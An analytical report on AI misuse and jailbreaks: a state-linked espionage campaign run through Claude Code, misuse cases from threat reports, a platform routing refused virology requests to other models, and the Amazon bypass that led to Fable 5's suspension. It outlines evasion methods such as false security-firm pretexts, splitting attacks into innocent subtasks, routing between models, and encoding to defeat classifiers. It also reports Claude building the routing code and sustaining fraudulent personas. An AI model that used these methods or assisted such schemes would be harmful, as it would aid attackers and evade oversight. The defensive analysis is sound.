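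Neither measure covers what the attacker gains. AISI notes that a model can comply with a request and still give an answer that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use, and FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the best models lose little ability when jailbroken, but a jailbreak that gives a beginner only what they could have found in a textbook isn't worth buying at either $58 or $14,200. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks that, like Anthropic's, takes account of the capability they add. If testers published those grades alongside the hours and dollars, readers could distinguish a seven-hour jailbreak that helps build a weapon from one that doesn't.

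## Reports of misuse and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Red-teamers attack models with permission and usually report what they find. Criminals and spies do neither, so most of what the public knows about them comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have caught. These reports are useful for checking developers' assumptions about attackers, although the companies choose which cases to publish.

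### A spying campaign that ran on Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

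The attackers don't seem to have needed an elaborate jailbreak. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked innocent on their own. Zhuo and colleagues later listed this kind of approach among the weaknesses of refusal training.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. But people chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, and decided what to steal. The estimate therefore measures how much labour the attackers saved, and doesn't show that someone with a tenth of their skill could have run the campaign.

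Claude's output was also unreliable. It sometimes included passwords that didn't work, or public information presented as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check it.

Monitoring eventually detected misuse that refusals had missed, because the campaign sustained a high volume of requests, at its peak thousands in total and several a second. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. By then some of the break-ins had succeeded, and a slower attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

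Outsiders have little way to check this account. Anthropic published no server addresses or malware signatures with it, and the company could see only what the attackers did through Claude. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and its monitoring works. Anthropic's longer threat report, published in September 2026, gives technical traces for several cases, and Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian operation's methods in July. An X user quoted by The National (2026) was therefore too harsh in complaining, when that report came out, that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

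### Who else the companies caught

The September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main hacking cases follow.

| Attackers | What they used Claude for | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage operation | Rebuilding malware whenever security products detected it | Over 20 organisations targeted, and email stolen from at least eight |
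| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Finding stolen passwords and keys, then taking data for extortion | Over a terabyte taken from one company |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching for unknown software flaws around the clock | About 50 targets, and more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month |
| One French-speaking activist | Attacking European parties, media and think tanks | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
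| Russian-speaking criminals | Attacking about 30 AI companies in four days | Keys stolen from an AI vendor, but no access to the unreleased Claude model they wanted |

The Russian operation is a clear example of an adaptive attacker outside the laboratory. Its agents tested the malware against security products, changed whatever the products detected, and repeated this until the products detected nothing. Nasr and colleagues' search attacks use much the same loop. However, the agents were adapting to antivirus software, so we can infer little from this case about how long Claude's own safeguards would survive such a search.

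OpenAI's reports describe less spectacular misuse. The cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mainly scams and covert influence campaigns. An earlier report (OpenAI, October 2025) described accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and writing scripts, targeted Taiwan's chip industry, and showed signs of working for Chinese intelligence. The security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already been tracking overlapping groups, which makes this case easier to believe than one that rests on OpenAI's records alone. Google has also published a threat tracker, but Anthropic cites it for a different problem, rivals copying a model by training on its answers.

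Refusals did hinder some of these people. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Claude refused to name real people as militants for a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

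In other cases the model had nothing obvious to refuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud wasn't visible within any one conversation. Anthropic found that Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange it sampled, although in a few of them Claude had recognised the harm in its reasoning.

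### Virologists behind a reseller

The biology cases in the September report matter most for the companies' frameworks. They involve working scientists, several with state funding, rather than the novices those frameworks start with. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, but it is concerned that the same research could support a weapons programme, possibly without their knowledge.

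In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network, but the operator was back within days. The operator then changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and checked that none of those requests reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

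Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used only two weak models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical. The safeguards didn't stop the attacker but did reduce the uplift, a benefit that a count of successful and failed jailbreaks would leave out.

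In the remaining cases, users got past the classifiers without any trick. Opus 5 drafted a grant application on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two toxin researchers also worked largely unimpeded. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, whereas these researchers were studying new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. It concludes that no classifier can both allow the benefits of such work and prevent the harm, and that the strongest biological capabilities can be offered safely only to verified users.

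### Assumptions that real attackers have already broken

Several of the limits that protections rely on failed in these cases.

| Assumed limit | What happened |
|---|---|
| Attackers pay for their own queries | The French-speaking activist worked for a month on stolen API keys |
| A ban keeps an attacker out | The biology platform's operator returned within days |
| An attacker uses one model | The platform sent requests that Claude would refuse to other models |
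| Attacks take a team | One activist got into at least 14 organisations |

Stolen keys are the most awkward of these for a developer. The victim pays for the queries, and the activist's software mixed the malicious traffic with the victim's own. Banning the key therefore also cuts off a legitimate customer. The attacker loses a key that could have been resold, but that deters much less than having to pass a new identity check after each ban.

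OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise reports that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. The lone novice with a $30,000 budget in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case does not closely resemble any of the main hacking groups. This isn't a fault in their method, since they were considering large-scale harm and a developer could repeat the calculation for each kind of attacker. But a developer that did the calculation only for the novice would leave out the attackers who have been reported.

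Such cases prove that these attackers exist but don't show how common they are. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Even a complete list of what it caught would leave the total unknown. A company that caught 20 campaigns faced 25 if it catches 80% of them, but 200 if it catches 10%. Nobody outside the company knows its detection rate, and the company may not know either. Some customers use services that don't retain their conversations, and the biology platform used one of these to hide what its users were asking.

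The sample probably also leans towards careless attackers. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed his server address and several passwords. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests tend to come from less sophisticated people, while more skilled attackers make their requests look beneficial.

The closest thing to a count is in biology, where Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search covered only activity that Anthropic could connect to those institutions.

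The reports also cannot establish how much difference AI made, because nobody can rerun a campaign without Claude. Anthropic thinks that several campaigns would previously have needed teams of skilled people, which is plausible given how fast the campaigns moved. But it acknowledges that the attacks relied on familiar methods such as phishing and stolen passwords.

Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit copying. It partly credits Fable's safeguards, and the bird flu case supports the idea that strong classifiers push people towards weaker models. Some caution is warranted, though, because the public had access to Fable 5 for only a little over two months of the period, and many criminals would have had no reason to pay for the most expensive model.

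### A release that depended on safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems. The case for releasing Fable 5 to everyone else therefore depended on those safeguards.

Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. The US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff then spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and Anthropic reported that none had found a universal jailbreak. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions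 on average.

Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could find and shut down any jailbreaks that worked, which it says caused real problems with customers. The biology platform shows why Anthropic thought this was worthwhile, since a company needs a record of conversations to investigate them.

Anthropic had also planned a hidden safeguard. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that Fable would have passed requests about developing advanced AI to a weaker model without telling users. After critics objected, Anthropic agreed to make the switch visible. Honest users benefit from knowing which model answered them, but a visible switch also lets attackers see that an attempt has failed, and adaptive attacks depend on that feedback.

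### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The reason was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and in one case also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

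Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models, and reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists could produce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. On this evidence, the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't already get elsewhere.

That comparison is strong evidence about the examples in the report, but weaker evidence about the technique. If somebody uses a bypass only on easy flaws, a weaker model can match the results. The bypass matters for security if it would also have let Fable 5 find difficult flaws that the weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities and gave access only to routine defensive work. Anthropic has more information about this than anyone else, but it also had a commercial interest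 in getting the suspended model back on sale.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure comes from a static test of one known method, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would stop future attackers, who will try other methods. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

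The government let selected American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day. In July, FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though they used only static attacks.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends partly on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier scores each request's risk from 0 to 100, and that answers become useful to an attacker when the request's true score is 60. Suppose the attacker can also disguise a request so that it scores 20 points lower.

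If the classifier blocks everything from 60 upwards, a dangerous request that should score 75 gets through because the disguise lowers its score to 55. If the classifier blocks everything from 30 upwards, the same disguised request is blocked. The disguise then works only on requests that should score below 50, and the answers to those are harmless. Jailbreaks that get past the classifier but gain the attacker nothing are considered minor, and Anthropic put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this category.

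Honest users lose Fable's help with everything between 30 and 60. They still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so they lose less than they would with an outright refusal.

A margin protects only against disguises that lower a request's score by less than the margin. Somebody who can make a dangerous request look completely innocent, for example by encoding it so that the classifier can't read it, would bring its score close to zero. Widening the margin further wouldn't stop that person unless Anthropic blocked almost everything.

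### Scoring the Amazon bypass

Anthropic proposed its severity scale for jailbreaks after the suspension, and Amazon is among the companies helping to draft it. Anthropic didn't publish scores for the Amazon bypass, but it disclosed enough detail to attempt a rough score.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do much more than existing tools allow | Low, since weaker models matched the results |
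| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Probably low, since it unblocked one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes few attempts and little skill | Unclear, since the request was simple but most of the output was a list of flaws |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find or obtain the technique | Probably high, since programmers make similar requests every day |

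The overall severity depends heavily on how one combines the criteria. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 3, and the bypass gets 0 for added capability and 1, 2 and 3 for the others. Adding the scores gives 6 out of 12, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them gives zero. Multiplication seems closer to the truth here, because a jailbreak that adds no capability does no extra harm however easy it is to find. Anthropic's June proposal contains no rule for combining the scores, so a government that adds them and a company that multiplies them could agree on every fact about a jailbreak and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

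The capability score also goes out of date. A bypass that scores zero because a rival's model offers the same capability may matter later if that rival improves its safeguards.

### Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall

The government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, and Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence. According to Gizmodo, the New York Times reported that the Trump administration had moved away from its hands-off approach to AI after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April. An executive order in early June asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release.

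The Center for AI Safety makes a better argument for the directive than the government did. Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous to release widely without safeguards. If people can easily bypass those safeguards, Fable 5 carries much of the risk that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5. On this view, a reported bypass deserves an urgent response even if the first examples look harmless, because nobody yet knows how widely the technique works.

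Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak isn't a reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases of leading models. Red-teaming evidence supports the claim that these vulnerabilities are universal. Requiring a model to have no jailbreaks at all would therefore amount to a ban on releasing models, and a government that wants such a ban should say so openly.

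The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the first few days and the other about what to do after the facts were known. A short restriction while experts tested the technique would have been reasonable if strangers might have been getting the abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5. The comparison with weaker models then removed most of the reason to continue it. The order itself is harder to defend, because it didn't tell Anthropic what to investigate and applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

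The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection, that offensive and defensive coding skill can't be separated. The Amazon bypass illustrates this, because a programmer has to find a flaw to fix it, and an attacker with the same list of flaws is part of the way to a break-in. If Mowshowitz is right, a classifier can block this kind of bypass only by also blocking a lot of ordinary security work, and the extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier are to be expected.

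The separation may still be possible at some stages. Defenders often need to find and repair flaws, but fewer of them need a complete chain of exploits against a system that somebody else runs. Anthropic tries to use this difference by having its classifiers treat exploit chains as clearly harmful and the search for flaws as ambiguous. Ambiguous requests are better judged by who the user is, which is why Mythos 5 is restricted to vetted organisations. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about biology after its toxin cases.

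The government also became more involved in releases. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In a letter, he reportedly said the company had agreed to look for security risks and to notify the government of malicious activity. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar worries about hacking. This suggests officials were concerned about the new models' abilities in general, not only about one bypass.

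### Fewer blocks, then a pause

Over the summer Anthropic made its safeguards less intrusive. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports the same 85% reduction for medical and biological questions and about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. The 85% figure there may be the August change counted again. One software company's founder told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions.

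Anthropic also introduced a system for businesses that is meant to protect their data as well as a no-retention promise would, while still letting Anthropic look for misuse. If the system works, it would close one of the gaps that the biology platform used.

A large fall in blocked requests can be good or bad for security. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A more accurate classifier could allow 850 of the harmless ones and still block all ten. A developer could get the same 85% reduction by narrowing the safety margin, but then dangerous requests would need less disguise to get through. Telling these cases apart would require attacking the old and new versions with the same budget.

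On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers. He said they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

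Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and some news coverage treated the two decisions as one. Neither decision affected models already on sale, including Fable 5.2, released on November 9 (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the delays to hurt the company much.

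The release pause follows from how risk grows with capability. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, yearly risk is proportional to the damage from a successful attack. If a new model makes that damage ten times greater and nothing else changes, successful attacks have to become ten times rarer to keep the risk constant. Classifiers that were adequate for Fable 5 can therefore be inadequate for its successor even if nobody has found a better jailbreak.

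*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), states that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. This is true of a single system, but the operator of the biology platform got around Claude's refusals by sending the requests to another company's model. A pause at Anthropic would not prevent this.
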